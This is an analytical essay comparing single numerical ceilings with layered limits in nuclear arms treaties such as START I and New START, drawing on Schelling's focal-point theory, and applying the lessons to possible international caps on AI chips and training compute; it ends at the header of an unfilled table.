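# Simple ceilings versus multi-parameter caps in arms control and AI compute agreements

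## Arms ceilings and the measures of AI computing power

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that rival states may hold, usually by capping something outsiders can count, such as missiles, bombers or warheads. Researchers have recently proposed similar agreements to limit the specialised computer chips used to train and run AI models. The proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, observes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while computing hardware occupies large sites and comes from very few factories, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

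Negotiators of an AI compute agreement will have to decide what to count and how many different things to count. Nuclear negotiators have sometimes settled on one or two prominent numbers and sometimes on many interlocking limits. Their terms are easiest to learn from a more ordinary example than missiles.

### The parts of a limit

Suppose two neighbouring countries, each worried about how much the other could carry to the border, agree to own no more than 100 lorries each. This limit is a *ceiling*, a maximum number of some counted thing that a party may hold. It doesn't restrict the size of the lorries, so a country with 100 ten-tonne lorries can replace them all with forty-tonne ones and raise its total capacity from 1,000 tonnes to 4,000. This is *substitution*, building more of what a limit leaves unrestricted to make up for what it restricts.

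The neighbours could instead cap total carrying capacity at 1,000 tonnes. Twenty-five of the big lorries would reach that limit. But a country could buy 500 two-tonne vans, which carry no more in total and can be in 500 places at once. If the neighbours cap both the number of vehicles, at 100, and their total capacity, at 1,000 tonnes, they prevent both workarounds. The equivalent for AI hardware is a *composite cap*, which limits several hardware measures at once. The double limit on lorries still doesn't restrict how fast they drive.

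A ceiling can be combined with sublimits and counting rules. A *sublimit* is a lower maximum for one category within the ceiling. For example, no more than 20 of the 100 lorries may have four-wheel drive. A *counting rule* fixes how much each item counts towards the ceiling, which may differ from its true capacity. Working out the capacity of every lorry at every inspection would be tedious, so the neighbours might agree to count each lorry of a given model as ten tonnes, even though some carry twelve and some eight. Both sides accept the error because an inspector can read the model off the bonnet.

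Newspapers would call this the hundred-lorry agreement, whatever was in the annexes. The 100 is its *headline number*, the ceiling (or the few ceilings) by which the public knows an agreement. A round 100 may also serve as a *focal point*, an outcome that each party expects the others to settle on because it stands out.

### START I and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, before the treaty took effect, and a protocol of May 1992 made Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan parties alongside the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, the treaty was in force from 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009, with ceilings on warheads and on delivery vehicles (the long-range missiles and heavy bombers that carry them) and many sublimits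 and counting rules. New START bound only the United States and Russia, which signed it on 8 April 2010. It took effect on 5 February 2011, as Woolf (2016) records in *The New START Treaty*, and the public knew it mainly for its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries still had no nuclear arms control.

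### What an AI agreement could count

AI chips have two main uses, training and inference. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to answer queries. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that the two place different demands on hardware and that inference itself has two phases. The model first reads the whole prompt at once, which resembles training, and the speed of arithmetic is often the limit. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip spends much of this phase waiting for memory.

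**Number of chips.** The simplest measure is the number of chips a party holds. It describes equipment, and capping it limits both training and answering, since both need chips. Its weakness is that chips differ in computing speed, so a count would treat one of Nvidia's H100 chips as equal to one of its older A100s. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives an example in which 5 H100s or 16 A100s fit under the same limit on computing speed.

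**Computing speed.** A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers of the kind that AI models use, and FLOP/s measures how many of them hardware performs per second. It matters most for training and for reading prompts, where arithmetic is often the bottleneck. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so a seller can quote several speeds for one chip. US export controls therefore use *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP at both lengths.

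Drafters also express a fleet's speed in *H100-equivalents*, meaning the number of H100s that would match it. A draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, fixes the unit at 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or a TPP of 15,840 (990 times 16). An agreement could set its ceiling in "chips" and still give a fast chip more weight than a slow one. The H100-equivalent is in effect a counting rule that measures only speed, and like the ten-tonne lorry it ignores other differences.

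**Memory bandwidth.** Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory. It is a property of equipment, and it mostly limits answering. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which take up 38 gigabytes after compression. The chip must read roughly all 38 gigabytes to produce one token. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it writes around 90 tokens a second for a single user. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 140 billion operations. An H100 could do the arithmetic for about 7,000 tokens a second if the weights arrived in time.

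*MLSYSIM* (2026), a mathematical model of AI hardware, gives a similar result for a smaller language model on a single chip, where 10% more memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8% and 10% more FLOP/s changed nothing. That calculation and the 90 tokens a second both assume one user at a time, which overstates the importance of memory. Operators commonly serve many users in a batch, so one pass through the weights produces a token for each user, and Ma and Patterson note that batching makes the writing phase less dependent on memory. Memory bandwidth is still the reason two fleets with equal FLOP/s can answer queries at quite different rates.

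**Interconnect bandwidth** is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it again describes equipment. It mainly affects training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) holds that fast links between chips are essential for training the most advanced models with current techniques, and it describes two ways to restrict them. A manufacturer could lock a set of chips into a pod with fast links inside and very slow ones to the outside. The other method is an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or on their total bandwidth. Bandwidth separates training from answering less cleanly than it used to, because the largest models no longer fit on one chip and answering also sends data between chips. Ma and Patterson argue, though, that the delay on each small message matters more for answering than bandwidth does.

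**Electric power.** A data centre's maximum draw, in megawatts, measures its equipment, and a cap on it would limit training models and answering queries alike. Measuring the work done would require the energy used over a period, such as a month. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about a kilowatt each. That ratio holds for the H100, but more efficient chips need less power for the same computing, so a fixed limit on power would permit more computing each year. Outsiders can also look for power use. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that the paper compares, five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden sites. The paper's catalogue of policies contains no cap on power itself.

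### Equipment held and work done

All the measures above describe what a party owns, so a party can break a limit on them without switching anything on. An agreement could instead limit what the party does with its chips. The usual measure is the total FLOP used in a training run, which is computing speed multiplied by time. Barnett calls limits on ownership *hardware caps* and limits on use *FLOP caps*. His example of a hardware cap is 5,000 trillion FLOP/s per actor, which might be enforced through a registry of chips and their locations. His example of a FLOP cap is 10<sup>21</sup> operations a month, which would need either a central cloud provider to ration computing time or counters on the chips themselves.

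A cap on total operations (FLOP) and a cap on hardware capacity (FLOP/s) restrict different activities. Barnett catalogued 36 technical advances behind two openly released language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing that each had required. Nine used a negligible number of operations but still needed substantial hardware to test. One of these was ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, whose experiments used almost no operations in total but needed 50,000 trillion FLOP/s of equipment. A FLOP cap would not have restricted those experiments, but they needed ten times the hardware allowed by the cap in Barnett's example. His figures come from published experiments and leave out failed attempts, so the true totals were higher.

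A limit on FLOP per training run also does not restrict inference, so a company could train one model below the limit and then serve it to as many users as its chips allow. A monthly allowance for all operations would cover both training and inference, but it would require metering all computation.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine the two approaches. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and bars any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The equipment limit supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>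 but only a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore hardly complete a prohibited run in secret, though it could fairly easily complete one just large enough to require approval. Real runs are slower, but the conclusion holds even at half speed, which doubles both times.

Limits on use also need counting rules. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It counts a run's operations in two ways, as their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic and as the raw total in the developer's format, and uses the higher number. Without a rule like this, a developer and an inspector could honestly report different numbers for the same run.

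### What another measure brings with it

The United States already limits two hardware measures at once, though it does so alone, through export controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials presume that they will refuse a licence to sell an advanced AI chip to China or Macau. They consider the sale case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and the exporter meets a list of conditions. Those two thresholds apply to each chip, so on their own they would not limit a buyer's total computing power, since the buyer could order more chips. One of the conditions therefore limits the total TPP that exporters send to China and Macau in a given product to half of what they have shipped to American customers.

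The rule's measures took a fair amount of drafting. The agency had to say where memory bandwidth ends and interconnect bandwidth begins, so it ordered that any data path between a chip and its memory must count as memory bandwidth unless it counts as interconnect. Otherwise a designer might have found a path that neither definition covered. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, the memory capacity inside the chip's package and peak power, although the rule caps none of these. An independent laboratory must confirm every reported figure except the power. The choice of measures also changes over time. In October 2023 the same agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, removed interconnect bandwidth from the tests that decide which chips its controls restrict.

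One government wrote those definitions and can change them when it likes. Rival states would have to agree on each definition, on who may check the figures, and on who settles disputes over what a definition means. A shorter list of measures means less to agree on, but it leaves each side free to build up whatever the list omits. What does each further measure add to an agreement, and how much more negotiation, verification and dispute does it bring?

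## The case for a few conspicuous ceilings

The best-known argument for keeping arms agreements short comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by Thomas Schelling, an economist whose ideas shaped arms control during the Cold War. Writers who cite the book in favor of simplicity usually have in mind its third chapter, on how people reach agreement when they cannot talk freely. The chapter supports simple limits but gives much less support to numerical ones, and most treaty ceilings are numerical.

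### Agreeing without talking

The chapter begins with a man who loses his wife in a department store, and they haven't agreed on a place to meet. He can't just predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go. They will find each other only if one place seems obvious to both and each is confident that the other thinks so too.

Schelling put puzzles like this to what he called an unscientific sample, at most about 40 people for each. They won only if their answers matched. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 tails. Asked where and when to meet in New York, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Asked to tick one of sixteen squares in a grid, 24 of 41 people ticked the top left. At that rate, two people would both tick the top left about one time in three, compared with a one in sixteen chance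 of matching if they ticked at random. Asked to divide $100 into two piles the same way as a partner, 36 of 41 people made two piles of $50.

In other versions of the game, the two players wanted different outcomes. In one, each player wrote down a claim to part of $100. Both got what they claimed if the claims totaled $100 or less, and otherwise neither got anything. Everyone would have liked more than half, but 36 of 40 claimed $50. In another, if both players chose heads, one won $3 and the other $2, and if both chose tails, the prizes were reversed. Of the 22 players who stood to gain more from tails, 15 chose heads anyway, because they expected the other player to choose it. If everyone had held out for the $3, every pair would have won nothing.

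A prominent answer works only if it is also the only one of its kind. Schelling gave people maps and asked where they would go to meet a fellow parachutist who had landed elsewhere in the area. One map showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, people chose the crossroads.

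The same thing happened when he asked people to name a sum of money, which they would receive if everyone named the same sum. Of 41 answers, 38 were powers of ten, but only 12 people matched, on $1,000,000. Nearly everyone had the same idea of a good answer, but too many sums fitted it.

Extra information can also hide a focal point. In one puzzle, a player with an income of $100 and another with $150 had to share a tax of $25 without conferring, and 12 of 16 people proposed splitting it $10 to $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people proposed an equal split. Something similar could happen to a compute agreement if its drafters proposed speed, memory and power together as measures, because each would make the others less obvious as the thing to count.

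### Agreeing across a table

Schelling thought governments negotiating a treaty use clues like these even though they can talk, because negotiators who have argued for months over complicated formulas so often end up with round numbers, equal shares or the terms of some earlier negotiation. A car salesman who works out his lowest price as $2,507.63 is practically asking the buyer to knock off the $7.63. The governments that funded the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration in the 1940s considered many formulas for sharing the cost and settled on a flat 1% of national product. After the Second World War, a number of Middle Eastern oil agreements moved within a few years to a fifty-fifty split.

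Schelling (1956) had described the underlying difficulty four years earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining*. There is usually a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no agreement. Suppose two states would each accept any common ceiling between 1,000 and 2,000 missiles rather than go without a treaty, and one wants a high ceiling and the other a low one. Wherever they stop, at least one of them would have given more ground to save the deal, and the other knows it. A negotiator holding out for 1,437 has no good reason to refuse 1,436, and then no better reason to refuse 1,435.

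A negotiator at 1,500 is slightly better off. He can ask "If not here, where?", and the other side has no more natural stopping place to propose. The justification for 1,500 may be thin, but both sides can see that no nearby number has one. A conspicuous term lets a party make one concession without appearing ready to make many more. Schelling gave the example of someone who has been demanding 60% of something. If he drops to 50%, he can hold firm there, but if he drops to 49%, the other side will assume that he is sliding and wait for him to slide further.

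His evidence here was weaker than for the puzzles. He ran no experiment in which people bargained aloud, and relied instead on outcomes that looked like focal points but could have had other causes. As he acknowledged, the United States, an influential party, also preferred the 1% formula. He claimed only that the need to coordinate expectations was one important influence on explicit bargaining. He did not expect governments that could talk to generally reach the same terms as governments that couldn't.

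### Why "no gas" held

The main powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. Schelling regarded this as a largely tacit agreement and asked why the two sides settled on no gas at all. They could have used it only against soldiers, only in defence, only from shells, or only after a warning, and some such limits might have been fairer or made more sense. But "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, which neither side was in a position to ask the other, while "no gas" raised no such questions.

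He saw the same pattern in the wars of the 1950s. In Korea the combatants kept to a line between atomic and all other weapons, and he thought a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to hold. In Indochina the United States sent the French equipment but no soldiers. If it had sent some, the other side would have had no way to tell how many more were coming.

From these cases he concluded that the terms must be "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives" and "cannot simply be a matter of degree". People who quote this sentence often omit that it is about tacit agreements and those that parties reach through partial or haphazard negotiation. Delegations negotiated START I and New START face to face, however, and wrote down the definitions.

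### How far the argument supports numbers

Where the argument does apply, it counts against numerical limits. In an appendix on nuclear weapons, Schelling observed that engineers could by then build them in an almost continuous range of sizes. He thought this made limits on size harder to settle on, because no size stood out from those next to it. He suggested a test in which several people privately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that only simple, all-or-nothing limits would be common answers, though he reported no results.

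A ceiling of 1,000 missiles does badly on this test because a force of 1,001 is not a different kind of force. Zero does well because owning one missile is plainly different from owning none. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles set a limit of zero. A freeze also does well, because "no more than now" can be stated without a number and Schelling noticed that bargainers are strongly drawn to the status quo. By his standard, then, a ban or a freeze is a stronger focal point than any ceiling above zero.

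His remarks on round numbers give some support to ceilings, since 50% is a number and is his own example of a place to dig in. But most of his evidence of this kind is about equal shares. A treaty ceiling normally settles both whether the two sides get the same limit and how high the limit is. The puzzles give a good reason to expect equal limits but little guidance on the level, and New START's 1,550 warheads isn't an especially round number.

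Schelling thought that simple limits based on differences of kind were the most likely to hold between enemies who could not negotiate properly. He also thought that round numbers and equal shares tended to bring negotiations to a conclusion. The common claim that he favoured simple numerical limits therefore conflates these two views, neither of which was advice to limit weapons by number.

When Schelling did discuss the number of missiles, in a later chapter of the same book, he argued against a low ceiling. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after a surprise attack to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker must fire more than two at each, or over 800 in all. If it has 800, the attacker must fire more than three at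 each, or over 2,400. So an attacker needs only slightly more missiles than its victim at a ceiling of 200, but more than three times as many at a ceiling of 800. A small amount of cheating therefore matters much less at the higher ceiling. Schelling called the model greatly simplified, but it showed that fewer weapons need not be safer.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) applied the test of simplicity to the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a treaty. Each side was holding back because it expected the other to resume if it did. He thought a pause on all tests would last longer than one that singled out particular yields, altitudes or types of bomb, since the two sides would probably not pick the same exceptions. He also admitted that without inspection neither side could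 be sure the other had stopped. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

The same essay contains an argument for long treaties. Schelling wrote that any single measure is likely to favour one side, and that the more measures negotiators put in a package, the more these advantages cancel out. He thought this helped to explain why Americans argued more over a ban on small tests than over a ban on all tests. So the comprehensive ban had two separate merits, its simplicity and its breadth. A ceiling on one kind of weapon is also simple, but it covers very little.

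He did not always apply his own test. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a memo that Schelling wrote during the 1961 Berlin crisis and that President Kennedy read. In it, Schelling recommended planning for nuclear strikes as bargaining signals. The difference between using one weapon, a dozen or a hundred would lie in how the Soviet leaders perceived the risk. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected, in line with Schelling's own chapter 3, that if the Americans used three weapons the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve.

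### The complaint of 1985

In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1985–86), Schelling put much of the blame on counting weapons. Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center in Washington, revisited the essay in a 2013 Arms Control Wonk post of the same name. According to Krepon, Schelling objected to "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers". He thought that hardly anyone had given a convincing reason, apart from saving money, for preferring smaller numbers, and that negotiators had no theory of what their limits were meant to achieve.

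He asked what would be worth limiting, and answered by considering what the weapons could do. He wanted each side to have cheap, reliable forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, but could not destroy the other side's forces in a first strike. He also wanted restraint in targeting and some means of ending a war. He thought that arms control had peaked, and ended, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. That treaty restricted missile defences and so left each side exposed to retaliation, which he thought made both of them careful.

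The treaties of the 1970s showed how a count can go wrong. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay from the Reagan years, argued that the real flaw in SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, was its reliance on numbers of delivery vehicles. By then the two sides were fitting many warheads to each missile, which put thousands of warheads on hundreds of launchers. A missile with ten warheads counted the same towards the ceiling as a missile with one, although the ten-warhead missile was a much better weapon for a surprise attack.

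Krepon agreed with most of Schelling's critique but defended the numbers. He thought they still worked as a temperature gauge, because outsiders can use them to see whether rivals are building up or cutting back, and states that have given up nuclear weapons can see that the others are making some effort. That is a good reason to publish a number, but a weaker reason to make it the main thing a treaty limits.

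### Practical advantages of a short list

Some arguments for a few ceilings don't depend on focal points. One is that legislators have to approve treaties, and they can understand a single ceiling and defend it to voters. Schelling thought judging a detailed limit took so much strategic analysis that getting the arguments widely understood might be next to impossible, even inside governments. The analysis could also go out of date before anyone signed. For example, a satellite that looked like a useful source of warning one year could look like a targeting aid the next.

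A number that everyone understands can also strengthen a negotiator's position. In his 1956 essay, Schelling argued that a government can gain bargaining power by staking its reputation on a demand, provided the public can see both the demand and the final result. A headline number meets that condition better than a page of definitions. But if the other government stakes its reputation on a different number, neither can concede without being accused of appeasement. A longer list of limits gives negotiators more places to make quiet concessions.

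Another argument for simple limits is that breaches are obvious, though this is truer of bans than of ceilings. Schelling wanted limits whose breach would be "an overt and dramatic act", and the first use of gas or of a nuclear weapon would be one. Deploying a 1,551st warhead under a limit of 1,550 would not be, and nobody would notice it without inspectors and an agreed way of counting. A simple ceiling makes it easier to define a breach, but whether anyone can detect one depends on what the ceiling counts.

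Finally, governments can go on observing a simple limit without a treaty in force. Each can stay under a number for as long as the other does, whereas inspections and data exchanges are hard to run without an agreement. The Reagan administration attacked SALT II as "fatally flawed" and then, as Time noted, observed it without ratifying it. SALT II is an imperfect example because it had several sublimits as well as an overall ceiling, but it does show that a government can keep to numbers it has refused to ratify when the alternative is an open arms race.

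### The test applied to AI

Computing power varies continuously, much as nuclear yields did by 1960. The closest equivalent of "no gas" would be no AI training at all. Short of that, an agreement could ban any training run larger than the largest yet made, freeze each party's stock of chips, or prohibit runs above a set number of operations, such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The ban on larger runs looks strong at first. It sets the limit at the size of the largest run so far, so anyone who broke it would have to set a record, which would be a notable event. A negotiator asked to allow a run twice as big could reply that there would then be no reason to refuse one four times as big.

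The exact limit may be unclear, though, because developers often keep the size of their largest runs secret and two companies may count operations differently. The word "yet" also needs a date, or the first violation would raise the limit for everyone. The parties would also have to decide whose record to use. Using the world's largest run would let a country that was behind scale up until it caught the leader, while holding each party to its own largest run would preserve the leader's lead. Settling these questions would give the drafters a specific number, probably not a round one.

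A freeze on chips is closest to "no gas" in its strictest form, in which nobody acquires any new chips and any delivery is a breach. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that most advanced chips come from one company, which suggests that outsiders would know where to look for breaches. But chips fail, and owners will want to replace them. If the rule allows replacements, the parties have to decide how many old A100s one new chip may replace, which again requires a conversion rate like the H100-equivalent. They also have to decide whether chips made for video games count. The freeze then becomes a ban on adding computing power, which is an ordinary ceiling set at whatever each party owned when the freeze began.

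A freeze also favours whoever owns the most chips. Schelling expected people who could not communicate to accept a lopsided outcome if it was the only one they could all recognise. The player who preferred tails chose heads because he had no way to make a counter-offer. A government at a negotiating table can make one, and the obvious counter-offer to a freeze at unequal levels is an equal ceiling. The freeze would then have to compete with equal shares, which players chose very often in the puzzles.

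The number 10<sup>24</sup> is the weakest of the three as a focal point, although it looks the simplest. It is round, but so are 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>, and the money puzzle showed that roundness helps little when several answers are round. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues itself uses two powers of ten, one for prohibition and one for approval. Roundness also depends on the unit. If drafters weighted each operation by the bit length of its numbers, as US export controls do when they measure a chip's speed, then 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 16-bit numbers would become 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Runs slightly above and slightly below the line look the same, and the line doesn't mark the status quo, since developers have already trained models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

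A number can still become conspicuous through use. In another of Schelling's puzzles, pairs of players had to choose the same letter from a set of five, and one player managed to propose R before the organiser stopped them from talking. Eight of the nine people who received the proposal chose R, though most of them could have won more with another letter. If one threshold kept appearing in drafts, negotiators might come to treat it as the natural place to start, whatever its technical merits. A written treaty with inspectors needs a limit that the parties can agree on and then measure, even if enemies could not have guessed it in silence. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with a definition attached may therefore be more useful than a ban on record-breaking runs when the record is secret.

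## The case for many interlocking limits

A ban on a whole class of weapon is one of the best limits available by Schelling's test. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the Americans proposed such a ban. They would stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years if both sides scrapped all their ballistic missiles in that time and kept their bombers. The Soviet side refused. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation to the START talks from 1989, explains in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) that his country was strong in land-based missiles and had no air bases near the United States, while American bombers could use bases close to Soviet territory. A ban on ballistic missiles would have been easy to state and remember, but it would have left the United States well ahead in the weapons that remained.

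Rival forces have different mixes of weapons, so a limit on one kind favours whichever side relies on another. A single limit on the whole force is fairer, but it lets each side keep the weapons the other fears most and make its cuts elsewhere.

The ceilings of the 1970s had shown a further weakness in a single count. SALT II, like the interim agreement of 1972, mainly limited launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles, and both sides kept adding warheads to each missile. By September 1990, under the counting rules that START I would use, the United States had 4.7 warheads for every delivery vehicle and the Soviet Union had 4.1. The extra warheads also made a surprise attack more tempting. If an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo and its missiles carry one warhead each, it needs two missiles to destroy at most one. With ten warheads per missile, it can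 threaten five silos with a single launch, so having as many missiles as the attacker no longer protects the defender. Secretary of State James Baker, sending START I to the president in the U.S. State Department's *Letter of Submittal* (1991), wrote that earlier agreements had slowed the growth in weapons only for a time.

### The limits and whom they bound

The START I negotiators capped delivery vehicles, warheads and lifting power together, and added sublimits for the weapons that worried them most. The table compares the final limits, which applied seven years after the treaty took effect, with what each side held in September 1990. The limits come from the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*. The holdings come from the U.S. government's commentary on the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

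| What the limit covers | Limit | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Heavy missiles | 154 | 0 | 308 |
| Accountable warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on all ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Warheads on heavy missiles | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| Warheads on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 | below the limit | below the limit |
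| Throw-weight (tonnes) | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

**Delivery vehicles and warheads.** The two main ceilings were 1,600 delivery vehicles, which required the Americans to cut 29% and the Soviets 36%, and 6,000 warheads, which required cuts of 43% and 42%. The warhead ceiling dealt with the problem of the 1970s, because each additional warhead on a missile now counted toward the limit. The vehicle ceiling stopped a party from keeping thousands of missiles with few warheads and adding more later. A party at both ceilings would have 3.75 warheads per vehicle, less than either side had in 1990. In practice, the warhead ceiling mattered more, at least for Russia. When the reductions ended in December 2001, Russia declared 5,518 accountable warheads, 92% of the ceiling, and 1,136 delivery vehicles, 71% of the ceiling, according to NTI's *START I*.

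A ballistic missile reaches the other side's territory in about half an hour and can't be called back. A bomber takes hours and can turn round, which makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack. The treaty therefore limited each side to 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, so a party that wanted its full 6,000 had to put at least 1,100 on bombers. Both sides had to cut their missile warheads, the Soviets by 48% and the Americans by 40%, but the rule suited the Americans better because they had the stronger bomber force.

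Only the Soviet Union had **heavy missiles** in service, all of them SS-18s with ten warheads each. Its 308 SS-18s in 1990 carried enough warheads to aim two at each of 1,540 silos, and the sublimit of 154 missiles halved that. Without this sublimit, the Soviet Union could have met the 6,000-warhead ceiling by scrapping other weapons and keeping every SS-18. The separate sublimit of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles was redundant in the finished treaty, which banned more than ten warheads on any missile and so already limited 154 missiles to 1,540 warheads.

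**Mobile missiles** travel on trucks or trains, and Baker described them in his letter as a special problem because they are hard to count once they leave their bases. The treaty's sublimit of 1,100 warheads on these missiles required no reductions, because neither side had reached it at signing. It limited how many warheads each side could move onto launchers that the other might lose track of. In practice it constrained only the Soviet Union, and later Russia, because the United States gave up its plans to deploy mobile missiles.

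**Throw-weight** is the weight that a missile can lift towards its target, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. A warhead ceiling alone would let a party take warheads off big missiles and put them back in a crisis. The throw-weight limit also covered a gap in the sublimit on heavy missiles. The negotiators defined a heavy missile as one with a throw-weight above 4.35 tonnes or a launch weight above 106 tonnes. They took both figures from the Soviet SS-19, so that missile did not count as heavy. The sublimit alone would have allowed a country to build any number of missiles of that size. The throw-weight limit of 3,600 tonnes allowed at most 827, and fewer if the country also kept heavy ones. It cut total Soviet throw-weight by 46% and allowed the Americans to increase theirs by half.

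The same numbers applied to both countries, but the limits on heavy missiles, mobile missiles and throw-weight fell almost entirely on the Soviet Union. In return, the treaty capped the number of cruise missiles on each American bomber. The Arms Control Association records two more concessions, made in politically binding declarations outside the treaty. Each country limited itself to 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea, and the Soviet Union kept up to 500 of its Backfire bombers out of the main ceilings. This illustrates Schelling's argument for large packages, because negotiators discussing only one limit would have had nothing to trade for halving the SS-18s.

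The layered limits still did not cover accuracy. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, Soviet engineers had kept improving the SS-18, so that half the force could do as much damage as the whole original force. The Americans had first wanted to stop the testing and modernisation of heavy missiles as well as halve their number, so that the remainder would become obsolete. The final treaty banned new types of heavy missile and any increase in their launch weight or throw-weight, but it allowed modernisation. A more accurate warhead weighs no more than a less accurate one and still counts as one warhead under the ceiling, so a country could improve accuracy without using up any of its allowance.

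### Deciding what counts as one warhead

Looking at a closed silo does not show how many warheads are inside. The negotiators therefore distinguished the physical object, which they called a re-entry vehicle, from the "warhead", which the treaty uses only as a unit of account. The ceilings apply to the number of "warheads" in this sense.

The two sides listed a warhead count for each existing missile type, six American and twelve Soviet, in a data memorandum attached to the treaty. An SS-18 counted as ten warheads wherever it stood. The old SS-11 counted as one, although some carried three, because nobody could aim the three separately. A launcher counted as full even when crews had taken the missile out, which avoided arguments about which silos were empty on a given day.

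Nobody could list new types of missile in advance, so each counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had flight-tested it with. To stop a party from rehearsing the release of ten while carrying two, the drafters made every release manoeuvre count, whether or not anything was released. They also set a minimum, in case a party tested a large missile with a suspiciously small load. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down. A missile that could lift 1,100 kilograms and had flown with 100-kilogram vehicles therefore counted as carrying at least four. Modern missiles devote about half of their throw-weight to re-entry vehicles, but Soviet negotiators insisted on 40% because some of their designs were less efficient.

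A party could also lower the number for an existing type by removing warheads, which negotiators called downloading. This is a cheap way to meet a ceiling and an easy one to reverse, so the drafters surrounded it with restrictions:

- No party could take credit for more than 1,250 removed warheads at a time.
- The Americans could download one named missile, the Minuteman III, and up to two other types. The Soviets could download two types besides the SS-N-18, a submarine missile that they had already cut from seven warheads to three.
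- Reductions on those other types could not exceed 500 warheads in all, or four on any one missile.
- Land-based missiles of one type with different numbers of warheads could not share a base.
- An owner that removed more than two warheads from a missile had to destroy the platform on which they sat and fit a new one.
- The SS-18 could not be downloaded at all, so each one kept costing the Soviet Union ten places.

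The rule about platforms is less strict than it looks. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges in its commentary that the treaty never defined a platform and gave inspectors no way to check the destruction. Each side decided for itself what to destroy.

The counting rules were most generous for bombers. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20. Each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight but could carry up to 16. Any more of these bombers counted at the full load for their type. A bomber with only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried.

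The table shows how the rules would apply to a small hypothetical Soviet force with every missile and bomber fully loaded. The load of four bombs in the last row is an assumption.

| Weapons | Delivery vehicles | Accountable warheads | Warheads carried |
|---|---|---|---|
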